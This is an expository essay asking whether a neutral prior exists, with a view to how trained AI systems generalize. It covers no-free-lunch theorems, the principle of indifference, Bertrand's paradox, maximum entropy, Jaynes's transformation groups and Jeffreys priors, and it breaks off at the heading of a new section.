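# Is there a neutral prior, and what does the answer imply for how trained AI systems generalize?

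## Why does data alone not settle what a learner will do next?

A prior is the set of weights a learner gives to competing hypotheses before it sees any data. The learner may be a statistician estimating the effect of a drug, or a program learning to sort photographs. As data come in, weight shifts from hypotheses that fit badly to those that fit well. The idea goes back to Thomas Bayes in the 18th century. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it across the sciences, used equal weights to express ignorance, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes recount in *The Bayesian Way* (2025). This was an early attempt at a neutral prior, one that would add nothing to the data.

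Whether a neutral prior exists matters for artificial intelligence because trained systems constantly receive inputs that were not in their training data. How a system responds to those inputs is its generalization. Training data are ambiguous when two or more rules fit them equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. The learner's inductive bias is whatever, besides the data, then determines which rule it learns.

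The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example of such a tie. Someone spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. Six oranges would cost too much, but one orange and eight apples cost the same as two oranges and six apples, so rechecking the total can't show which combination they bought.

### Bayes' rule

Take a hypothesis $H$ and some data $D$. The prior $P(H)$ is the weight on $H$ before the data. The likelihood $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability that the data would have if $H$ were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the weight on $H$ afterwards:

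$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the learner starts with a 1% prior on two-headed. Five heads in a row have probability 1/32 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed one, so the posterior on two-headed rises to about 24%. After ten heads it is 91%. After twenty, learners who started at 1% and 0.1% are both more than 99.9% sure the coin is two-headed, so the difference between their priors hardly matters.

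Examples like this lead people to expect data to wash out the prior. That happens here because the two hypotheses give different probabilities to the observed tosses.

### A function on nineteen numbers

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example where that condition fails. An unknown function $f$ maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Arithmetic is modulo 19, so results wrap around (18 + 2 is 1). The learner sees that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must predict $f(0)$.

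Most people would guess 0, from the rule $f_1(x)=x$. But consider

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

which works out to $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ modulo 19. The added product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ matches all three observations, and $f_2(0)=9$. There are plenty more where that came from. Each of the 16 unseen inputs can go to any of 19 values, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them go with each possible answer at 0.

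Family size alone does not favor $f_1$ over $f_2$. A small family is less likely to fit the data by luck, and $f_1$ is one of only 361 straight lines of the form $a_1x+a_0$, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But Ebtekar and colleagues show that $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361 functions, $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. They built this family backwards from $f_2$, so it looks rigged, but a learner with no prior preference for straight lines has no grounds for treating it as rigged and the other family as natural. Low degree is not a dependable guide either. The function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it terribly.

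A learner might try to avoid taking sides by giving each of the $19^{19}$ functions the same prior weight. After the three observations, $19^{16}$ functions survive, still with equal weights, and the probability that $f(0)=0$ is $19^{15}/19^{16}=1/19$, the same as before any data arrived. Even if 18 of the 19 values are observed and all lie on $f(x)=x$, the probability that the last one does too is still $1/19$, so a learner with this prior can only memorize.

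A learner with a lopsided prior does learn, but what it learns depends on which functions the prior favors. As an illustration, suppose a learner spreads half its prior weight evenly over the 361 straight lines and the other half evenly over all functions. Exactly one line, $f_1$, passes through the three observed points, and its share of the first half is 1/722. The functions in the second half that fit the data have a total weight of 1/13,718, which is 19 times smaller, so the posterior on $f_1$ is 95%. If the 361 rigged-looking cubics replace the straight lines and everything else stays the same, the same three observations give a posterior of 95% on $f_2$. The first learner confidently predicts 0 and the second confidently predicts 9, although both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

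### No free lunch

Results of this kind are known as no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version using only counting. Suppose a function assigns one of $k$ outputs to each of $n$ inputs, and a learner observes its outputs at $m$ of them. Exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit those observations, and at every unseen input they divide evenly among the $k$ possible outputs. So whatever method the learner uses, its prediction at an unseen input is right for one in $k$ of those functions.

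*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the point with an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history.

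David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute proved the best-known versions of the No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s. They show that, for a broad range of ways to score errors, every learning algorithm has the same error on inputs outside the training set when averaged evenly over all target functions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies this to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back data and keeping the best. Over all target functions, keeping the worst method instead wins as often as keeping the best, if each win is weighted by its size.

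Experience with past problems doesn't settle which function a learner should expect next. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to a series of problems. If each of the $19^{19}$ functions has a number, then a series of problems, each with its own function, is also a function, from a problem's place in the series to the number of that problem's function. Predicting the next problem's function from the earlier ones therefore means predicting an unseen value of this larger function. A learner that has seen complete answers to a million past problems still faces equally many continuations for every possible next function.

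They apply the same argument to evolution. In their example, each creature in an infinite population is hard-wired to compute some function on the nineteen numbers. The creatures receive one input each day, and only those that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population held all functions in equal proportion, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input, and only one in nineteen of them survives day four. Selection here follows the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, with the first generation as the prior. If the first generation had leaned towards functions that simple circuits can compute, the survivors would do better, since returning the input unchanged is one of those functions.

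None of this proves that learning is hopeless. An even average over all functions is a peculiar choice, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that average, past cases are no evidence about future ones, as George Boole noticed in 1854 for balls in a bag that are each equally likely to be black or white. It is therefore unsurprising that all methods tie.

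Real problems do not look like draws from such a world, either. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2024) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of two standard image collections, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, to well below the size of a direct encoding. Uniformly random labels could almost never be compressed this much, so the paper rejects a uniform draw with very high confidence.

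Wolpert does not dispute any of that. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he describes the even average as a tool for comparing algorithms and denies that the theorems treat the uniform prior as true or privileged. He objects that saying "the world is not uniform" does not tell anyone which non-uniform prior to use. He adds that if one algorithm beats another on some priors, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded by this last step, because an even average over priors needs as much defense as an even average over functions. They seem right about that, but Wolpert's objection stands without it. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar objection, that defending a bias by its past successes relies on past problems again.

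A weaker claim survives the dispute and does not rely on an average. Any learner that draws conclusions from data alone will do badly in some situation where another such learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this for most standard learning problems, and they accept that every such learner therefore has an inductive bias. They point out that many practical methods also take as input a model chosen by the user, which makes the bias explicit. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes a parallel position as the establishment view among Bayesians: rationality requires coherent beliefs and updating by Bayes' rule, but it does not dictate the starting prior.

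### More data of the same kind

Write out Bayes' rule for two hypotheses and divide one equation by the other. The denominator $P(D)$ cancels, leaving

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}.$$

The posterior odds of two competing hypotheses are their prior odds times the likelihood ratio, also known as the Bayes factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence distinguishes the hypotheses through this ratio. If both give the data the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however much data there is. For independent observations, the likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for each observation, so if each of these is 1, adding more such observations leaves the product at 1.

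So a learner who begins by thinking $f_1$ a thousand times as probable as $f_2$ will still think so after seeing the values at 4, 8 and 11, even a billion times each. Both functions can become much more probable as the data rule out other functions, but the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

The two functions differ by $(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, which is zero modulo 19 only at the inputs 4, 8 and 11. A single observation at any of the other sixteen inputs would therefore rule out at least one of the functions.

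The claim that two rules fit a very large training set equally well is a strong one, because small differences in fit compound. If each observation is even 1% more probable under one rule than under the other, a thousand independent observations multiply the odds in its favor by about 21,000. The claim is easy to overapply to rules that fit almost equally well, which enough data can tell apart.

Statisticians call a more general version of this non-identifiability. Suppose the unknowns split into two parts, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the probability of the data depends only on $\theta_1$. Then, for any given value of $\theta_1$, the data do not change beliefs about $\theta_2$. Beliefs about $\theta_2$ can still shift indirectly if the prior ties it to $\theta_1$. Sosa and colleagues observe that a Bayesian analysis can go ahead here, where the classical approach gives no sensible answer,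 but they add the old quip that "there is no Bayesian free lunch". Some or all of the answer about $\theta_2$ comes from the prior.

Many learners never compute a posterior, and a neural network does not explicitly compute one during training. It must still produce some output on inputs where the rules that fit its training data disagree, and the data do not determine which output. How well a prior describes those outputs is an empirical question.

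### Four things that "neutral" can mean

If the prior decides the ambiguous cases, a neutral prior would be very useful. But people who ask for neutrality have meant at least four different things by it, and later sections test each one.

The simplest idea of a neutral prior is *equal weights*, with no hypothesis getting more than any other. The uniform prior over the $19^{19}$ functions fits this, but a learner that starts from it learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen. Equal weighting also depends on which hypotheses are listed. For example, the learner above that put half its weight on straight lines and half on functions in general was, in a way, treating two possibilities equally.

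*Independence of description* is a separate requirement. A learner can describe the same coin by its probability of heads or by the odds of heads against tails. A prior that is neutral in this sense leads to the same conclusions whichever description the learner uses.

Others want the prior to have *the least influence on the conclusion*, so that the posterior reflects the data as far as possible. This is a sensible aim where the data bear on the question, as they do with the coin. But the odds between $f_1$ and $f_2$ come entirely from the prior, whether they are one to one or a thousand to one, so no prior has less influence on them than any other.

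Finally, neutrality might mean *good performance whatever the truth*. The no-free-lunch results rule out the strongest version of this, but Sterkenburg distinguishes two more modest goals. A method is reliable if its predictions converge on the right ones across some very wide class of possible truths. It is optimal if it does about as well as any rival method, so it succeeds wherever success is attainable. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz pursues a form of optimality with meta-induction, which predicts by weighting other methods according to their track records. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), he insists that it is not bound to any particular prior. The most ambitious candidate is the Solomonoff prior, which favours the outputs of short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version that measures a program's length relative to the information a learner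 already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point.

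## Is it neutral to treat every possibility alike?

Laplace's use of equal weights followed from his view of probability. He believed that earlier causes fix every event, so for him probability measured only what people do not know, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains. To find the probability of an event, he listed the cases about which he was equally undecided and divided the number of favorable cases by the total. For example, someone who knows nothing that favors any face of a six-sided die gives each face a probability of 1/6. The economist John Maynard Keynes later gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that alternatives get equal probability if there is no known reason to expect one rather than another.

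The principle has a good record in some fields. Poker players bet money on odds that treat every order of a shuffled deck as equally likely. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), the principle's best-known modern defender, recounts how James Clerk Maxwell used a judgment about equally possible cases to predict the viscosity of gases. The predicted dependence on density seemed to defy common sense, but experiments confirmed it. Anyone who rejects the principle outright has to explain successes like these.

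### How to divide up the possibilities

To apply the principle, someone first has to list the alternatives. Someone who lists the outcomes of a die roll as "six" and "not six" gets a probability of 1/2 for a six. The mistake is easy to spot because "not six" covers five outcomes that are each just like "six". The fix is to keep splitting the cases until none can be divided further.

This remedy doesn't work for a continuous quantity, whose range can always be split further. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we know nothing else, what is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

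Suppose a cube's side can be any length up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that it is at most 1 cm. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But the area of a face can be anything up to 4 square centimeters, and cubes with sides of at most 1 cm have face areas of at most 1 square centimeter. If all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The volume can be anything up to 8 cubic centimeters, and the same small cubes have volumes of at most 1 cubic centimeter, so if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8. All three calculations describe the same cubes. Statisticians call a change from side to volume a reparameterization, and a weighting that is even before the change is usually uneven after it.

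Weighting the cubes so that the logarithm of the side is uniform gives the same answer for side, area and volume, because the logarithms of area and volume are just two and three times the logarithm of the side. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed this weighting for positive quantities before he found the more general rule discussed in the next section. But it needs a smallest cube, and the answer depends on its size. If the smallest side is 0.25 cm, the probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 2/3, and this probability approaches 1 as the smallest side approaches zero. The weighting also keeps the answer the same only when we switch between powers of the same quantity. If we instead make the logarithm of the combined weight of each cube and its packaging uniform, we get a different answer.

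The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous puzzle of this kind in the 1880s. It concerns the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The chord is longer exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the center. The probability is 1/2 if the distance from the center to the midpoint is uniform, 1/3 if the chord's two ends fall uniformly on the circumference, and 1/4 if the midpoint falls uniformly over the area of the disk. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the puzzle as a proof that equal weights need not stay equal when the possibilities are relabeled.

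A common reply is that Bertrand's question is incomplete, and that it has an answer once someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Van Fraassen objected that if the problem already specifies which quantity is uniform, nobody needs the principle of indifference, which was supposed to supply that information. Shackel (2007) takes up this objection in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. A learner might instead try to be indifferent between the ways of choosing a chord and average over them, but Shackel argues that the same difficulty then arises in deciding how to weight them. There are infinitely many ways to spread probability over the chords, and infinitely many ways to spread weight over those, and they do not all lead to the same average.

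### Ten successes in ten trials

The problem also arises when there is no geometry and only finitely many possibilities. Suppose each attempt at something either succeeds or fails, and the first ten attempts all succeeded. How likely is the eleventh to succeed?

Eleven trials, each a success or a failure, can come out in $2^{11}=2048$ different sequences. If every sequence has the same weight, then after ten successes the two remaining sequences, one ending in a success and one in a failure, are equally likely, so the probability of another success is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a thousand successes. This is the uniform prior over functions from the previous section in a simpler setting, and it can't learn here either.

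Laplace instead gave equal weight to every possible success rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1. A process with success rate $\theta$ produces ten successes in a row with probability $\theta^{10}$, and eleven with probability $\theta^{11}$. Averaging both over all the rates and dividing gives

$$P(\text{next success}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{11}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{10}\,d\theta} = \frac{1/12}{1/11} = \frac{11}{12}.$$

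For $r$ successes in $n$ trials the same calculation gives $(r+1)/(n+2)$, known as Laplace's rule of succession.

Both answers come from equal weights, but Laplace's assigns them to the possible totals of successes. In eleven trials, the total can be anything from 0 to 11. Each of these twelve totals gets a weight of 1/12, divided evenly among the sequences that have that total. Only one sequence has eleven successes, so it gets the full 1/12. Eleven sequences have ten successes, so each gets 1/132. After ten straight successes, the only sequences still possible are the one with eleven successes and the one whose single failure comes last. The odds of another success are therefore 11 to 1, which is Laplace's probability of 11/12.

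The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this choice when he tried to turn inductive reasoning into a branch of logic. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, illustrates it with three individuals and one property. Each of the eight possible *state descriptions* specifies which individuals have the property. Grouping together those with the same number of individuals that have it leaves four *structure descriptions*. Suppose the first two individuals have the property. Equal weight on state descriptions gives a probability of 1/2 that the third has it too, while equal weight on structure descriptions gives 3/4.

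Carnap preferred equal weight on structure descriptions, because it allows learning from experience. That is a good reason, but it is not neutrality. He judged the weightings by the conclusions they lead to and kept the one that led to sensible ones. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he went further and described a whole family of rules. For trials with two outcomes, they predict the next success with probability

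$$\frac{r+\lambda/2}{n+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number that sets how slowly the learner moves away from 1/2. Laplace's rule has $\lambda=2$. With $\lambda=100$, ten successes out of ten bring the probability of the next one only to about 55%, and with $\lambda=0$ they bring it all the way to 100%. Treating the two outcomes alike does not settle $\lambda$, because every rule in the family does that.

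### Maximum entropy

A learner usually knows something about the possibilities. Suppose someone has learned that a particular die averages 4.5 over many rolls, where a fair die averages 3.5. Equal weights on the six faces contradict this information, but many other distributions fit it. For example, the die might show a one 30% of the time and a six 70% of the time. That would be an odd conclusion, since nothing in the information rules out the other four faces.

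Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, recommends choosing, out of all the distributions that fit the information, the one with the greatest entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if one outcome is certain and greatest if all outcomes are equally likely. A learner that has no information and maximizes entropy therefore gives every outcome equal weight, so the principle of indifference is a special case of maximizing entropy.

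For the die, the task is to maximize $H$ subject to two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and the mean $\sum_i i\,p_i$ is 4.5. The standard method attaches an unknown constant to each constraint ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ here) and sets the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero:

$$-\log p_i - 1 + \alpha + \beta i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\beta i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{\beta j}}.$$

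Each face is therefore more probable than the one before it by the same factor, $e^\beta$. The required mean fixes this factor at about 1.45, which gives:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

This distribution has an entropy of about 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die and 0.88 for the die that shows only ones and sixes.

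Jaynes supports the method by counting how many different sequences of rolls of the die would produce a given set of frequencies. For a large number of rolls $M$, the logarithm of that count is close to $M$ times the entropy of the frequencies, so the frequencies with the greatest entropy can come about in the most ways. In a thousand rolls, they can come about in roughly 22,000 times as many ways as frequencies whose entropy is lower by 0.01 (in natural logarithms).

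He does not claim that a real die must behave like this. If the rolls keep differing from the prediction, something else is constraining the die, and the difference is a clue to what it is. His example is J. Willard Gibbs's statistical mechanics, which amounts to maximizing entropy. Around 1900, it gave the wrong heat capacities. Physicists eventually found that the missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels.

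The counting argument does treat every *sequence* of rolls alike, however, and that is the weighting that makes it impossible to learn from ten successes. Jaynes applies the method to whole sequences of successes and failures, given only the expected number of successes, and gets independent trials that all have the same fixed probability of success. He counts this as a virtue, because the method adds no connection between trials that was missing from the information. But a learner can only learn from past trials if they bear on future ones. If the expected number is half the total, or if there is no information at all, the prediction after ten successes is 1/2.

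To get anything like Laplace's 11/12, the learner has to apply maximum entropy to the unknown success rate instead. That rate is a continuous quantity, and the formula for $H$ does not carry over directly. If an integral simply replaces the sum, the result changes when the learner switches from sides to volumes. Jaynes starts from a discrete set of points and lets them crowd together, which leads to

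$$H_c = -\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the reference measure, which describes how densely the points are packed around each value of $x$. A change of description alters $p$ and $m$ in the same way, so their ratio, and therefore $H_c$, does not change.

But if the learner knows only the range of $x$, the distribution that maximizes $H_c$ is proportional to $m$, so the prior is just the reference measure the learner chose. The probability of a small cube is 1/2 if points are evenly spaced along the side of the cube and 1/8 if they are evenly spaced in volume. Jaynes acknowledges this ambiguity, and writes that it is the ancient one that has always plagued Bayesian statistics. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that maximum entropy handles the random chords no better than indifference does and runs into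 a further paradox of its own.

Even in discrete cases, maximum entropy depends on somebody having listed the right outcomes. If the outcomes of a die roll are listed as "six" and "not six", the distribution with the most entropy gives each 1/2. Jaynes thought the method might be the final solution for discrete cases, at least, but that seems too optimistic.

### Jaynes's reply from symmetry

Jaynes's second idea for finding the reference measure starts from the requirement, which is hard to dispute, that a person who has the same prior information in two problems should assign the same prior probabilities in both. So he asks people to be indifferent between problems rather than between events. If a change turns a problem into an equivalent one, the prior must stay the same. Mathematicians call a suitable collection of such changes a transformation group.

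One of his examples has two observers counting random events in order to estimate how often they occur. The observers' clocks run at different speeds, so where one finds a rate of $u$ per tick, the other finds $cu$. Let their priors be $f$ and $g$. Both are describing the same process, so the rules for changing variables require $f(u)=c\,g(cu)$. If neither of them has any idea of the time scale, they are also in the same state of knowledge, and $f$ and $g$ must be the same function. Therefore

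$$f(u) = c\,f(cu)\quad\text{for every } c>0,$$

and the only solutions are proportional to $1/u$. This is the logarithmic weighting from the cube factory, now with a reason behind it. Jaynes points out that being positive is not enough to justify using it for a quantity. What matters is whether a change of scale leaves the problem as it was.

Jaynes then applied the same reasoning to Bertrand's chords. The problem does not specify which way the observer is facing, how big the circle is or where it lies, so if there is a definite answer, it can't depend on any of these. He imagined long straws falling on a circle to form chords, and looked for the probability density of a chord's midpoint.

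Rotating the observer changes nothing, so the density depends only on the midpoint's distance $r$ from the center. Changing the size of the circle also changes nothing, so the density per unit of area must be proportional to $r^{k-2}$ for some positive $k$. The probability of a long chord is then $(1/2)^k$, which is 1/2 if $k=1$ and 1/4 if $k=2$. As with the cube factory, the answer still depends on which power of the distance is uniform. But if the circle is moved slightly under the same straws, the new midpoints follow the same law only if $k=1$, so the probability is 1/2.

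Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution very closely.

### Straws, darts and sticks

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that Jaynes's three symmetries do not pick out a single answer, although for decades even Jaynes's critics tended to accept that they did. Drory does not dispute the mathematics of the straws, but argues that Jaynes's answer depends on the choice of straws as the example and does not follow from the symmetries alone.

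When the circle slides under a fallen straw, the line stays fixed and the midpoint of the chord moves. Drory suggests throwing darts instead, with each dart marking the midpoint of a chord. Now when the circle slides, the midpoint stays fixed and the chord changes. The same requirement that position make no difference now means that the density must be equal at every point of the disk, which gives 1/4. The remaining answer, 1/3, comes from spinning a needle to choose a point on the circumference and spinning it again to choose a direction from there. In each case Drory derives the result from rotation, scale and position, as Jaynes did.

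Darts and needles only pick out points and angles, and somebody then has to draw the chord. This may look contrived, so Drory also ran an experiment in which the fallen stick itself forms the chord. He stood a thin pointed stick upright at a random point on the edge of a circle and let go. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 drops, and 123 of those chords (33.9%) were long. This is close to 1/3 and far from the 1/2 that Jaynes found with straws.

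Shackel had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In Jaynes's argument, one straight line cuts many circles, so the chord in one circle determines the chord in the next. That is true of straws, but Bertrand asked about a chord in a circle, and his question doesn't relate that chord to chords in other circles.

Jaynes answered the charge that he chose his experiment to suit his result. He argued that any rain of straws that gives a different distribution of chords must give different distributions on different circles, which would take a lot of skill to produce. This explains well why his own experiment came out as it did, but it does not apply to the stick that Drory deliberately released from the edge of the circle. The critics make the stronger case, which is that the symmetries give an answer only together with a procedure for choosing the chord. Drory still thinks the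 method is useful once someone has specified the procedure, particularly if it does not directly select the quantity of interest. Shackel later proposed a principled limit on where indifference applies, in a 2024 book with the same title as his article.

### Where symmetry fixes an answer

Giving every possibility equal weight works most clearly for a finite set of things that really are interchangeable. If a card problem does not mention the order of the deck before the shuffle, its solution has to stay the same however the 52 cards are rearranged, and only equal weights meet that requirement. A deck already comes divided into cards, whereas someone has to decide how to divide up hypotheses about the world or the goals that an AI system might acquire.

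According to Jaynes, the transformation group completely determines the prior for continuous unknowns if it has as many free parameters as the problem has unknowns. For example, the unknowns might be the center $\mu$ and the width $\sigma$ of a bell curve. Someone who has no idea of either the location or the scale can both shift and stretch the problem, so the prior must be proportional to $1/\sigma$. If they could only stretch it, the prior would have the form $k(\mu)/\sigma$, where $k$ can be any function.

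A problem can also have too many symmetries. In a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises, a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and the question is how likely it is to be at least three-quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed, the answer is 1/3. Jaynes admitted that he could not see how to apply his method here. He suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no prior could respect all the resulting symmetries.

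His treatment of an unknown success rate is the most revealing case, because it leads back to the ten successes. He imagines a large population whose members hold conflicting opinions about the rate. Everyone receives the same new piece of evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. If the spread of opinions across the population is the same afterwards as it was before, Jaynes calls the population completely ignorant. Only one prior has this property:

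$$f(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

Jaynes's prior puts most of its weight near success rates of 0 and 1, and he thinks that is sometimes right. A chemist who finds an unlabeled jar and sees one small sample dissolve in water will expect every other sample to dissolve too. Laplace's rule gives only a 2/3 probability that the next one will. With Jaynes's prior, once there has been at least one success and one failure, the probability of another success is the observed frequency, as it is at the $\lambda=0$ end of Carnap's family. After ten successes and no failures, the posterior weights don't add up to a finite total, and they concentrate overwhelmingly at a success rate of 1.

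After one success and one failure, this prior becomes Laplace's uniform prior, so Jaynes considers Laplace's choice right for somebody who already knows that both outcomes are possible, which the chemist does not. Which prior represents ignorance therefore depends on what the learner knows about the process. In his later textbook chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, Jaynes still called translating such knowledge into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

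## Can a formal rule find a prior that adds nothing of its own?

Jaynes's method needs someone to judge which changes leave a problem the same. Harold Jeffreys had proposed a more mechanical approach in 1946. His rule calculates the prior from the statistical model alone. The model is a formula for the probability of each possible result of an experiment, given the unknown quantity. Two people who use the same model get the same prior, whatever they believe and however they write the unknown quantity.

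### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

The rule depends on how well an experiment can tell neighboring values of the unknown apart. If the model gives a result $x$ the probability $p(x\mid\theta)$, the Fisher information at $\theta$ is

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right],$$

where the average runs over the results that the model predicts for that $\theta$. It is large where a small change in $\theta$ makes a big difference to the probabilities of the results. With plenty of data, a good estimate of $\theta$ typically misses by about $1/\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. So $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$ measures how many distinguishable values the experiment packs into a short stretch near $\theta$.

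The Jeffreys prior is proportional to that density:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)}.$$

With several unknowns, $I$ becomes a matrix whose entries are averages of products of the derivatives, and the prior is the square root of its determinant. This is still a kind of equal weighting, but of distinguishable steps instead of the lengths or volumes used in earlier attempts.

The proof that it survives reparameterization takes one line. If $\varphi$ is another way of writing $\theta$, the chain rule multiplies the derivative of $\log p$ by $d\theta/d\varphi$, so

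$$\sqrt{I(\varphi)} = \sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|,$$

which is exactly how a probability density changes when the variable changes.

For a coin with probability $\theta$ of heads, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/\theta$ for heads and $-1/(1-\theta)$ for tails. Squaring and averaging gives $I(\theta)=1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, and the Jeffreys prior is

$$\pi(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

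(the $\pi$ on the right is the number). It gives a probability of 1/3 that $\theta$ is at most 1/4. Applying the rule from scratch to the odds also gives 1/3 for odds of at most 1 to 3, which is the same claim. More tosses multiply $I$ by a constant, which drops out when the prior is scaled to add up to one.

With the Jeffreys prior, the probability of another success after $r$ successes in $n$ trials is $(r+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which is Carnap's formula with $\lambda=1$. After ten straight successes, that probability is $21/22$, or about 0.955. The prior that Jaynes derived for complete ignorance is usually named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane.

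| Prior | Shape | Probability of an eleventh success |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | constant | 11/12, or 91.7% |
| Jeffreys | $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ | 10.5/11, or 95.5% |
| Haldane | $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$ | 1 (as a limit) |

A longer streak shrinks the difference between these answers but not their ratio. After a thousand straight successes, Laplace's prior gives a failure a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and Jeffreys's gives about 1 in 2,000, and the ratio stays close to two however much longer the streak gets. The prior therefore still matters a lot when estimating the failure rate of something that has never failed.

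Under Jeffreys's rule, it no longer matters whether the statistician describes the cube factory's output by side or by volume, but it does matter which one the factory measures. The formula gives no answer until someone specifies a measurement, and that has to come from outside the rule. Suppose a ruler measures the side of a cube with a bell-shaped error of fixed size. The Fisher information is then the same for every side length, so the prior is uniform in the side and the probability of a small cube is 1/2. If the factory instead measures volume by dropping cubes into a tank of water, again with an error of fixed size, the prior is uniform in volume and the probability is 1/8.

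### The same tosses, two priors

The prior can even depend on when an experimenter intended to stop. Suppose two people toss the same coin, and each gets nine tails followed by a head. One planned to toss ten times, while the other planned to toss until the first head. This sequence has probability $\theta(1-\theta)^9$ under either plan.

The Fisher information differs, because it averages over all the results that could have occurred. The first plan always takes ten tosses, so the information is $10/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. The second takes $1/\theta$ tosses on average, so the information is $1/[\theta^2(1-\theta)]$. Taking square roots gives two priors:

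$$\pi_1(\theta)\propto\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}, \qquad \pi_2(\theta)\propto\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

After the same ten tosses, the first person gives the next toss a 13.6% chance of heads and the second gives it 9.5%. The gap is much smaller after ten straight successes, when the chance of another success is 95.5% if the plan was to run ten trials and 95.2% if the plan was to stop at the tenth success.

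This conflicts with the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on $\theta$ only through the likelihood, so two results with proportional likelihoods should support the same conclusions. Bayes' rule with a fixed prior always satisfies the principle. Jeffreys's rule violates it because the prior depends on tosses that never happened. Many statisticians find this hard to accept, since the plan has no effect on the coin.

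Jeffreys priors also cause a problem when evidence accumulates. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) point out in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* that adding a second, different experiment can change the Jeffreys prior. Starting again from the new prior then gives a different posterior from using Bayes' rule to update on the second experiment. So a person who uses Jeffreys priors must either keep a prior that is no longer the Jeffreys prior or revise beliefs in a way that Bayes' rule does not allow.

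### Priors that leave the most to learn

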